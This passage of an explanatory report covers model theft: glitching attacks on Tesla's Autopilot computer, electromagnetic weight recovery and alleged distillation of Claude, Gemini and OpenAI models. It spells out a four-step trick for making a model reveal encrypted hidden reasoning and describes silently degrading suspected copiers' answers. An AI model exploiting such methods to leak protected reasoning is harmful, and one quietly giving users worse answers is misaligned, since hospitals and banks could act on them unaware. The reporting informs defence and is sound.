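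### Copying the rest of the driving system

Other parts of a self-driving system are much larger than a filter with 13 unknowns. They include perception models, which recognise pedestrians, signs and vehicles, and end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into steering and braking. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have copied either kind out of a car. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list model extraction among eight types of attack on a car's vision, but they discuss it in general terms. They say it relies mainly on repeated remote queries, which a model running inside a car may not accept.

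Recent research has focused more on misleading cars than on copying them. In *The Ghost Navigator*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied how fake satellite signals can mislead positioning systems like Apollo's. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) catalogued 58 attacks on robots and similar systems, some on self-driving, and found that most attention went to what the machines perceive and how they act. They caution that the number of papers reflects research interest rather than danger.

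Older laboratory work shows that an attacker who can query a perception model directly can copy it. In *Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars*, Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues (2021) copied a pedestrian detector using artificial images. The copy scored 85.7% on how well its boxes overlapped the correct ones, against 96.1% for the original. Using the copy, the team could fool the original by altering images by 7%, compared with 5% when they used the original itself. They also copied a traffic-sign classifier with 91.69% accuracy, against 97% for the original, but they counted an answer as correct if the right sign was among the model's top five guesses out of 43. The team worked at Bosch on a product that defends against such attacks, and they didn't copy either model from a car. *MEAOD* (2023), a study of the same kind of attack, found that success depended mostly on having good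 images to send.

Someone who can only watch the car has a harder task, because they can see what it did but not exactly what its sensors detected. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) copied a decision-making model by imitating its behaviour, but in a simple simulation of a cart balancing a pole. The copy rarely performed well unless the attacker used the same family of training algorithm that the original was trained with.

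Research on training cars to imitate human drivers suggests how a copied system would go wrong on the road. *IGDrivSim* (2024) found that a simulated car struggled to learn good driving from human examples alone when it couldn't observe what the human could. A following car would have the same problem. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that small errors also accumulate, because each one takes the car into situations the examples didn't cover. A copy that steers half a degree off course looks almost perfect when someone checks each moment of a recording separately, but at 20 metres a second it would drift 1.7 metres sideways in ten seconds if nothing corrected it.

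A model can still learn something about driving from a car's motion observed from outside. In *Imitation Learning from Observations*, Wang, Acerbo and colleagues (2024) estimated the unseen control inputs from a car's recorded motion, then trained a driving model on those estimates. Their data came from human drivers, which is lawful to collect with the drivers' consent and doesn't require copying a competitor. A company that wants a model that drives well can do the same, so it has less reason to follow a rival's car than to try to get the rival's model itself.

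## The Tesla Autopilot computer opened by researchers in 2023

A company that wants a rival's driving model can buy one of the rival's cars and open the computer inside. In December 2023, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin reported breaking into the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed while the driver supervises. They gained full control of the computer by briefly disturbing its power supply, and could then read its software, a secret key unique to that computer, and video and location data left by a former owner. It is less clear whether they got usable copies of the driving models, but their later work on a newer Tesla computer suggests that a determined rival could.

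### Making the computer accept the wrong software

The Autopilot computer is supposed to run only software that Tesla has approved. When it starts, a security processor checks the software's digital signature, a code that only Tesla can produce but the computer can verify. Each piece of software then checks the next before starting it. This process, called secure boot, begins with a small program that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the chip.

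A chip needs a steady voltage to run these checks correctly. If an attacker briefly lowers the voltage at the right moment, the chip can make a mistake, such as skipping the step that rejects a bad signature. This attack, called voltage glitching, can work even if the software has no bugs. According to *Security Highlight* (2024), an analysis by Keysight, which sells test equipment, the students Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob used such a mistake to start a more permissive version of the operating system, which let them log in.

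### What they obtained

According to the abstract of the talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), the attack can extract any code and user data from the system. The researchers also extracted the key that the computer uses to prove its identity to Tesla's servers. Someone with that key might be able to pose as the car, but Tesla could refuse connections from that one computer.

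The abstract mentions the driving models only as something that Tesla's security protects from competitors. Keysight reports that the team extracted some of Tesla's proprietary material but couldn't read other data because it was encrypted. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin researchers hack Tesla's autopilot*, which summarises an interview in *Der Spiegel*, reports that competitors could use the information to replicate a significant part of an Autopilot system. None of these accounts describes anyone doing so.

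A rival that obtained the models couldn't simply install them, because they are designed for Tesla's cameras and chips. But it could distil a new model from them using its own driving recordings.

### The deleted video, the €600 and Tesla's silence

The team bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer. Press reports agree that the team found a former owner's data but differ on how much. The *Der Spiegel* summary mentions one deleted video and some GPS data, while The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* mentions videos of several journeys. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart* adds that the computer had apparently not overwritten the deleted video. That is plausible, because deleting a file usually removes only its index entry, and the contents remain until the computer reuses the space.

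The widely reported €600 covers only the tools. Keysight reports that the team needed several months to get the timing and shape of the disturbance right. If three people had worked on it for three months at €5,000 a month each, their time would have cost €45,000. Repeating a known attack is much cheaper than developing it, though, and Keysight argues that any professional hardware laboratory could do it.

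The team told Tesla about the flaw before the talk. Tesla didn't answer *Der Spiegel*'s questions, and Halfacree's *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* also reported no public response. Tesla invites such reports, and its *Product Security* page lets researchers register themselves and a vehicle for good-faith testing. The team considered Tesla's security good overall and saw little danger to drivers, since an attacker has to remove the computer from the car.

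### The same weakness in newer cars

The team later attacked Hardware 4, the Autopilot computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports that mostly the same attack worked and that they found no new protection against it. On the one chip they measured, it succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once every six seconds at about 33 attempts a second. Tesla must have designed the chip well before the December 2023 talk, so this doesn't show that it ignored their earlier report.

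Designers can make such attacks much slower. If the chip had to make the same mistake in two independent checks, the attack would succeed about once in 42,000 attempts, or about once every 21 minutes. With three checks, a success would take about three days. A forced delay after each failed start would multiply these times, but a car's computer may need to restart quickly on the road.

Chips can also detect the disturbance itself. *Happy Little Accidents*, the abstract of a 2025 TROOPERS conference talk, describes a glitching attack on a Mercedes-Benz immobiliser, the device that stops a car from starting without its key. According to the abstract, voltage and clock monitors were among the protections that made the device more resilient. The researchers found a vulnerability but made only partial breakthroughs.

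### Encrypted weights and keys held in the chip

Hardware 4 has a separate defence for the weights, the parameters of the driving models:

1. The car downloads the weights from Tesla in encrypted form.
2. Tesla sends the key to the weights, which it has encrypted for that particular computer.
3. The computer decrypts the weights inside protected memory belonging to its AI processor, a kind of trusted execution environment. They never leave it in readable form.

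Kühnapfel and colleagues concluded that an attacker could still extract the key to the weights, because the key passes through memory that the team's attack can reach. The attacker could then use it to decrypt the downloaded file on another machine. The chip's root keys, from which it derives others, seemed safe. The hardware loads root keys directly into a slot in its encryption engine, which uses them without exposing them to software. The team recommends using such slots wherever possible.

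Many cars have a hardware security module. According to the trade magazine Electronic Design, it stores keys and verifies signatures but is harder to adapt than software when the rest of the car receives regular updates.

Giving each car its own key limits the damage if a thief extracts one car's identity. It does much less to protect the models. Cars of the same type normally run the same weights, so opening one computer could expose the model in all of them.

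### Recovering weights from electromagnetic emissions

A processor also has to calculate with the real weights, and its circuits emit electromagnetic signals as it does so. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from these signals on two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano.

The signal depends partly on how many of the binary digits in a result are 1s. Suppose an attacker knows that a weight is 3, 4 or 5, and records the signal while the chip multiplies it by 1, 2, 5 and 7. The signal strengths are 2, 2, 4 and 3. The attacker works out what each guess would have produced:

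| Guess | Products | Number of 1s in each | Correlation with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 6, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 20, 28 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 25, 35 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.90 |

The weight is therefore 3. Real graphics processors do many calculations at once, which hides the signal in noise, so the attacker needs millions of recordings. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports about 15 million for the Jetson Nano.

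| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make the recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to line them up | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Most recordings needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The network, the smallest version of the image-recognition model EfficientNet, has about 5.3 million parameters, so even the larger set of recovered weights was less than 0.2% of the total. At the team's rate of six minutes per weight, recovering all of them would take about 60 years on one machine, or seven months on 100. On the Orin Nano, the deeper layers process four weights together, which raises the number of guesses from 256 to about 4.3 billion. Horvath and colleagues didn't have the computing power for that, though they think a well-funded company or government might.

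They also made the attack easier by assuming that the attacker knew the network's architecture and inputs and had an identical device to practise on. They removed the cooling hardware to reach the circuits. None of these experiments was on a car's computer. The Autopilot computers from 2016 and 2017 used Nvidia chips, but Tesla has used its own design since 2019. For a car like a Tesla, extracting the key to the weights is the greater threat, because it would give the attacker the whole model at once.

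The technique is improving. A network uses each weight with many different inputs, and *Kraken* (2026) combines the resulting signals to learn more about that weight. Its tests close to the chip were on image-type layers, and its attempt to recover a language model's weights from further away was exploratory.

Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which a carmaker can't do once it has sold the car. Shielding and deliberate noise can help, as can having the chip do its multiplications in a random order. With nine weights in random order, an attacker would need roughly nine to 81 times as many recordings, depending on how well they combine the nine moments at which each weight might be used. Ten days of recording would become between three months and more than two years. But such defences can slow the processor, and a car has to react immediately.

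### Flaws that last as long as the car

A carmaker can fix a software flaw with an update. Plaskett and Hudson (2025), in *Technical Advisory*, describe such a flaw in the unit that connects a Tesla to the mobile network. In versions before 2025.14, the flaw let someone with physical access take full control of the unit.

In December 2025, a speaker at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress described a flaw in the program fixed in every Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip. No update can change that program, so the flaw cannot be patched. The speaker used fault injection on a development board to read the program and then found the flaw. An attacker can exploit it on other boards over USB, which is easier than fault injection. Chaos Computer Club's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* explains that the exploit also works on Autopilot 2 and 2.5, the computers from 2016 and 2017.

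Cars often stay on the road for more than ten years. Replacing a €1,000 computer in a million of them would cost €1 billion, which is hard to justify just to protect old models. The company would also lose less from a theft if it no longer sent its best models to old cars, but owners would still be at risk because an old computer can hold records of recent journeys.

### What investigators lose when a car is locked

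The Berlin team pointed out that the security protecting Autopilot's code and models from competitors also keeps outsiders from accessing camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain crashes.

Data from an Autopilot computer became evidence in a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and injured another person. Tesla said it didn't have key data from the crash, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. The plaintiffs' lawyers gave a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents to the hacker greentheonly, who had also helped the Berlin team. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), quoting the *Washington Post*, reports that he found the data within minutes, marked for deletion. The lawyers' most important evidence, in their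 view, was a video that included this data, according to a CBS report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tesla crash recording*. In 2025, a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

The hacker could do this because the copy was readable. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the storage as unencrypted in Tesla's older Autopilot computers and encrypted in newer ones, and they warn that outsiders are losing the chance to analyze the system. They also confirmed a hidden mode that lets the car drive without regularly checking that the driver's hands are on the wheel. Regulators would want to know about such a feature, and outsiders had to break into the car to find it.

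The lock is useful for more than protecting Tesla's models. It keeps someone who buys the computer from a scrap dealer from watching the former owner's journeys. It also makes recordings more reliable as court evidence, because an owner with full control of the computer could alter them.

Tesla could give investigators crash recordings without exposing its models, because Hardware 4 already has a separate key for the model weights. It is harder to make sure that access doesn't depend on someone suing the company. The car could let its owner export the recordings, or Tesla could give a regulator the means to read them. Either option would need checks on who is requesting the recordings, because a stalker could use the location data.

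The law gives owners and investigators some access to vehicle data. US rules require carmakers to make tools available for reading event data recorders, which store details such as speed and braking just before a crash but don't store Autopilot's video. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users a right to data from connected products, including cars, with limited exceptions for trade secrets. A 2024 US exemption from the copyright ban on breaking digital locks lets owners access their vehicle's operational data, but it doesn't require the carmaker to help.

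### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets security requirements that a vehicle type has to meet before it can go on sale in countries that apply the rule, including those of the EU, the UK and Japan. The United States doesn't apply it. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing security risks, and must assess each vehicle type against a list of threats in Annex 5. Several entries match what the Berlin team did:

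| Entry | Threat | Protection the Regulation calls for | What the team obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.1 | Extraction of copyright or proprietary software | Access controls on the vehicle's data and code | Autopilot code |
| 19.2 | Unauthorised access to the owner's personal information, such as location | Design and access controls that keep unauthorised people out | A deleted video and GPS data |
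| 19.3 | Extraction of cryptographic keys | Secure key storage, such as a security module | The computer's identity key |
| 31.1 | Leaks of personal data when the car changes user | Best practice for storing personal data | The same video and GPS data, from a scrapped car |

Annex 5 doesn't mention model weights, but entry 19.1 probably covers them as part of the software. Recovering weights from emissions fits less well, because Annex 5 lists the interception of "interfering radiations" but the matching protection applies to data sent to or from the vehicle.

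The break-in doesn't prove that Tesla broke these rules. The Autopilot computer attacked in 2023 dates from 2019, before the Regulation took effect, and the Regulation requires proportionate protection, which an attack can still defeat. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that approval relies heavily on audits of the manufacturer's processes, unlike approval under conventional vehicle rules. The approval authority also tests a sample of the security measures.

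Manufacturers often build the required system on ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for security engineering in road vehicles. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne, recommends this and a threat analysis for each vehicle type. The Regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote on the expertise that approval authorities need.

Under the standard, companies rate a threat by how feasible it is and how badly it could harm road users' safety, finances, privacy or use of the vehicle. The Autopilot attack takes expert skill and months of work, but the tools are cheap and the board is easy to buy. Its effect on most road users is small, so a company could rate it as a low risk. Stealing a model mainly hurts the manufacturer, and the standard lets companies decide whether to count such losses. The Regulation defines risk more broadly, as harm to an organisation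 or an individual, so an authority could still ask how the manufacturer protects its models.

The Regulation also requires forensic data, but only for analysing cyber-attacks, and it leaves access to other vehicle data to national and regional law.

The manufacturer's duties last until no vehicle of the type is still in use. It has to monitor vehicles already on the road, respond within a reasonable time to threats that need a response, and report at least once a year on whether its protections still work. If it can't repair a chip, it would have to find other measures, such as no longer sending new weights to the affected cars, refusing connections from scrapped computers, and erasing personal data when a car changes hands.

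## Large-scale copying of general-purpose models that hospitals, banks and carmakers use

Tesla trains its own driving models, but many hospitals, banks and carmakers rent general-purpose language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developers accuse rivals of copying these models by sending them millions of requests through fake accounts and training their own models on the answers. In September 2026, three US government agencies backed the accusation and named six Chinese companies. The evidence that someone collected answers on a large scale is fairly strong, although outsiders can't check most of it, but there is weaker evidence about which models those answers helped to train. Efforts to stop the copying could also affect hospitals and banks, because one recommended defence is to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them, and an honest customer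 could be wrongly suspected.

### The campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its model, Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other models' answers, politically safe rewrites |
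| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, image recognition |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

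Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same month, describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning. Google reported that its systems recognised the campaign as it happened. It attributed the copying attempts to companies and researchers around the world. ARY News' *Hackers flooding Gemini AI with prompts to copy model capabilities* instead blames adversaries in countries such as China, Russia and North Korea, but Google's report discusses the state-backed hackers in other sections.

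OpenAI disclosed another campaign on 30 September. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI linked a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

The US government's fullest account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI released on 8 September 2026. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

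### How the answers train a copy

The simplest way to distil a model is to train the copy, or student model, directly on the original's answers. At each token, training raises the probability that the student gives to the token the original chose. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at a university in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's models further.

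The copier can also use the original model to grade the student model's work. Suppose the student writes four solutions to a programming problem and Claude scores them 3, 9, 5 and 4 out of 10. Training then makes the student more likely to write solutions like the second one. The student improves without copying any of Claude's text. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude this way.

Reasoning is especially valuable, because the steps towards an answer teach more than the answer does. Developers usually hide the full reasoning or show only a summary, so copiers look for ways around this. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. A more technical attack, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes, exploits the way some services store reasoning:

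1. The developer encrypts the model's hidden reasoning and sends it to the customer's software as an unreadable block. The software returns the block with the next request, so the developer doesn't have to store it.
2. The copier saves the block and inserts it into a different conversation, sometimes with a weaker model from the same developer.
3. The developer's system makes the block readable to that model, as it would in an ordinary conversation.
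4. The copier asks the model to write out what the block contains.

Independent researchers showed in early July that this worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It stopped working after the researchers told the companies. OpenAI said the requests it saw in the campaign against it were "not necessarily successful".

These methods refine a model that already exists. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million, or about 0.002% of that. The copied material could still matter a lot in the last stage of training, when a few thousand good examples can change how a model solves problems. But it couldn't have given DeepSeek the basic model, so the agencies are probably overstating it when they describe distillation as the core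 of these companies' strategy.

### Why a copy may lack the original's safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and usually run separate filters on inputs and outputs. The filters aren't part of the model, so a copy trained on the model's answers doesn't acquire them. The copy could learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but someone collecting solutions to programming problems has little reason to include any. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that copying capabilities without the matching safety measures makes misuse more likely. OpenAI says the original's safeguards apply to the answers users see, so a model trained on extracted reasoning may not inherit them.

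This expectation is reasonable, but Anthropic's February post includes no tests of the copies to support it. Some copiers will add their own safety training. A hospital or bank considering such a model would have to run its own safety tests, for example by asking the model for another patient's records or for help avoiding money-laundering checks.

A company that copies a model may also deliberately make the copy behave differently from the original. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A bank that used such a model to assess political risk in China could get evasive answers without realising it.

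Anthropic alleged in its September threat report that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware. If a hospital or bank sent any of those requests, its confidential text went to a company it had no contract with.

### Testing the agencies' dates

The agencies state that DeepSeek copied from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But at least eight of the 12 came out after the original versions of both. DeepSeek kept updating them, so the later versions need checking too:

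| American model on the list | Released | Next release of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025, after an experimental version the same day |

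V3.1 came out two weeks after GPT-5, which left little time to use GPT-5's answers, but the later V3.2 could have drawn on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stated period is still wrong, because nobody could have collected answers from either model by mid-2025. Most likely, the copying continued until late 2025 and the agencies gave the wrong end date.

The case about R1 is harder to defend because DeepSeek last updated R1 before Grok 4 and GPT-5 existed. The list also leaves out o1, the 2024 OpenAI reasoning model that would have been the obvious source for the original R1. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal on security law. They may have done this with o1, but the advisory doesn't support that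 claim.

The list for Moonshot also has an odd entry, GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to download. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without a fake account.

These errors don't show that the allegations are false, but they matter because the agencies list the models without giving their evidence, so readers have to rely on the agencies' care. The advisory also isn't entirely independent of the companies. CyberInsider, a security news site, notes that the advisory repeats the claim about MiniMax changing models within 24 hours, which Anthropic had published in February.

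Anthropic's own evidence is more specific. The company matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and compared MiniMax's timing with its published product plans. Other companies saw some of the same activity. But Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, and its totals count requests sent rather than examples used in training. The agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, so some of its traffic may have been ordinary work. OpenAI's claim about Moonshot has less support, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that the company offered no hard evidence for it.

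### Denials, and the case that distillation is normal

Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that the company credited changes to the model's architecture. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had copied his company's models. The agencies later alleged that Moonshot trained K3 on significant data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 dates from June, so Moonshot would have had only a few weeks to use it.

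DeepSeek had already told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from those models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly. That explanation is plausible for the original versions, but it doesn't address Anthropic's claims about fraudulent accounts. The other four companies don't appear to have published detailed rebuttals.

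Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in July, according to the Reuters review. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. They have a point about the technique, which American companies use too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's description of copying as theft "a somewhat loaded position". Developers such as Google trained their own models on other people's text, often without asking.

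The stronger complaint is about how the copiers got access. A company or person that uses fake accounts to enter a service that has excluded them breaks its terms, whatever they do with the answers. Theft of trade secrets is harder to prove, because anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, makes this point but accepts that the case would be different if copiers obtained the full hidden reasoning. The July attacks were aimed at that reasoning, so a future lawsuit could be stronger than the OpenEvidence cases if the developer can show that an attack succeeded.

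No law or sanction aimed at distillation itself appears to have followed the advisory. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reported in mid-October that the US had not put the companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, whether or not they have copied anything. It could still hurt the same companies. If Moonshot lost all overseas computing, its releases could be 12 months or more apart instead of six, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

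### Spotting abnormal accounts

The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts receive and share what they find. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs: round-the-clock use without the pauses a person would take, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, individual subscriptions with the traffic of a large company, and groups of accounts that behave alike.

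Simple rate limits do little against this kind of copying because the requests are spread across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges come to about 690 per account. Moonshot's relayed requests went through 5,380 accounts, at fewer than six a day per account. The July requests to OpenAI averaged four per user over two days, and a doctor could easily send more. The developer therefore has to link accounts through shared payment methods, timing and wording. This can reveal, for example, tens of thousands of near-identical requests for careful data analysis from hundreds of accounts, each of which would be ordinary on its own.

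Ordinary use by hospitals, banks and carmakers can show several of the same signs as copying. A hospital's software may process records all night, a bank may reach its usage limit on the first day of a new fraud-screening system, and a carmaker may send every driver's questions through one account. Teaching hospitals also face the tighter checks that Anthropic has placed on educational accounts, which fraudsters often exploited.

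The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report from October, gives Anthropic's claimed false positive rate as less than 0.1%. If that applies to requests, a hospital group sending 20,000 a day could have up to 20 of them wrongly flagged. If it applies to accounts, a developer with a million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. The average would also understate the risk for institutions whose traffic is visibly automated.

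### What altered answers would mean for a clinician or a bank

The perturbation defences tested on the gallbladder classifier changed answers for everyone, or for any query that looked unfamiliar. The agencies suggest changing answers only for users suspected of copying the model. Some of the suggested changes keep the content correct, such as varying the style or reaching the same conclusion through different reasoning. Others make answers worse, such as limiting the depth of reasoning or quietly switching the customer to a weaker model. Help Net Security also lists adding noise to the output, which in a written answer can mean choosing a less likely word and could be dangerous when the answer gives a drug dose.

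Suppose a hospital uses a model to check discharge letters for dangerous drug combinations, and the model caught 95% of them in the hospital's tests. If it were replaced without notice by a weaker model that catches 85%, the hospital would miss 30 of every 200 combinations instead of 10, and its staff would still trust the original test. A bank that used the model to draft reasons for refusing loans could send applicants false explanations, for which the bank would be legally responsible.

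The agencies advise developers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour. Help Net Security's account does not mention notifying hospitals or banks. CyberInsider reports that the agencies advise degrading answers only in high-confidence cases, which would reduce mistakes but not eliminate them.

A wrongly flagged hospital is also less likely than a real copier to notice that its answers have been altered. The agencies report that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect this. A hospital could do the same by sending the model a fixed set of 200 questions every day. A fall from 190 correct answers to 170 would be far too large to be chance, which would typically move the score by about three. But this repetitive, automated traffic could itself be flagged, so the hospital should arrange the test with the developer first.

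Openly blocking the account would be safer for patients, because a clinician who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. But a copier also learns that it has been caught. The agencies describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks one, which is probably why the agencies favour secrecy. Open blocking is still better for verified hospitals and banks, because a developer can telephone a known customer, and the customer can insist on a contract that rules out silent changes.

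Developers can also protect a model's reasoning without changing its answers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data copiers harvested by about 90% to 99%. Zhou describes one method that stops users from editing the conversation history and another that separates models so that an older one can't reveal a newer one's reasoning. Anthropic measured the result itself and can count only the copying it detects. The reduction also applies to hidden reasoning, so copiers could still collect ordinary answers. Still, protecting the reasoning is a much better defence for clinical use, because honest customers get the same answers as before.

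### Sharing intelligence

Someone who copies a model by spreading requests across several developers, cloud companies and resellers may look harmless to each of them. If those companies compare IP addresses, domains, request volumes and timing, they may find that the requests belong to one campaign. Anthropic used reports from partners to support some of its attributions, and OpenAI passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum and the government.

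Sharing warnings between developers creates two risks for hospitals and banks. If a developer shared the text of suspicious requests, it could pass on patients' or customers' details, so it should share only technical data. If one developer wrongly flagged a hospital, the hospital might also lose access to several services at once, including its backup. Shared warnings should therefore include the reasons for the suspicion and a way to withdraw them.

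### A hospital's or bank's own model

Some institutions fine-tune a general model on their own records. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, called Google the "canary in the coal mine" for attacks that would reach smaller companies. He gave the example of a firm whose model had been trained on generations of its private thinking about trading, and said an outsider could in theory distil some of it.

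Copying a firm's own model might be easier than copying Claude. If the firm started from a public model, the copier can start from the same one and needs to learn only what the firm added. A rival who wants to predict the firm's trades would care more about whether the copy matches the firm's model than about whether it is accurate. Copying a hospital's model could also breach patients' privacy. The family-practice model wrote out passages from real notes, so a copier who collected its answers would be collecting patients' records.

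No theft of this kind appears to have been publicly reported. Google's report says that a competitor "could" target a model tuned for financial analysis, but gives no example of this happening. The closest documented dispute, OpenEvidence's, concerned a chatbot's hidden instructions. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such thefts haven't happened, because a bank might not notice the copying and would have little reason to announce it.

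Monitoring should work better for a model that only staff can use than for a public chatbot. If a bank's traders each ask 200 questions a week, one who sends 5,000 is asking 25 times as many as a colleague. An insider can't easily spread the requests over thousands of fake accounts, because the bank issues the accounts. The bank loses that advantage if it uses the same model in a chatbot for customers, so it should keep the trading model separate.

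## How the losses are measured

A bank whose trading model was copied would have to show what it had lost, and the amount would depend heavily on how the loss was calculated. In one US case over health-insurance software, the figures for a single theft ranged from about $0.8 million to $285 million. The firmest public figures come from cases in which employees and contractors misused files or code they had access to. There appears to be no confirmed case of a hostile outsider copying a hospital's, bank's or carmaker's model through queries.

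### Four ways to price a model

- Build cost is what the owner spent on data, labels, computing and staff.
- Lost licences are the profits the owner would have made if the copy hadn't existed, including profits lost by cutting prices to compete with it.
- The copier's saving is the development cost that the copier avoided.
- A reasonable royalty is the fee that the owner and the copier would have agreed on beforehand.

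Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner can claim its own losses plus any gain to the copier that those losses don't already cover, or a reasonable royalty instead. The cost of building a model is a poor measure of harm because the owner still has the model. This measure is used mostly in criminal cases, where the sentencing guidelines let judges estimate a loss from the cost of developing the information, its market value or its fall in value, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains. The cost also depends on what the owner counts. DeepSeek's disputed figure of about $5.6 million for training V3 excluded earlier research and experiments.

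### What a 5,000-query copy might be worth

Suppose someone copies a gallbladder-cancer classifier with 5,000 queries, as in the experiment on RadFormer. Every price here is an assumption:

- A query costs $0.50.
- An expert label costs $20, which pays two radiologists for two minutes each at $300 an hour.
- Engineering and computing cost $150,000, with or without copying.
- The clinical study and regulatory approval cost $500,000, with or without copying.
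- The owner makes a profit of $20,000 a year from each hospital.

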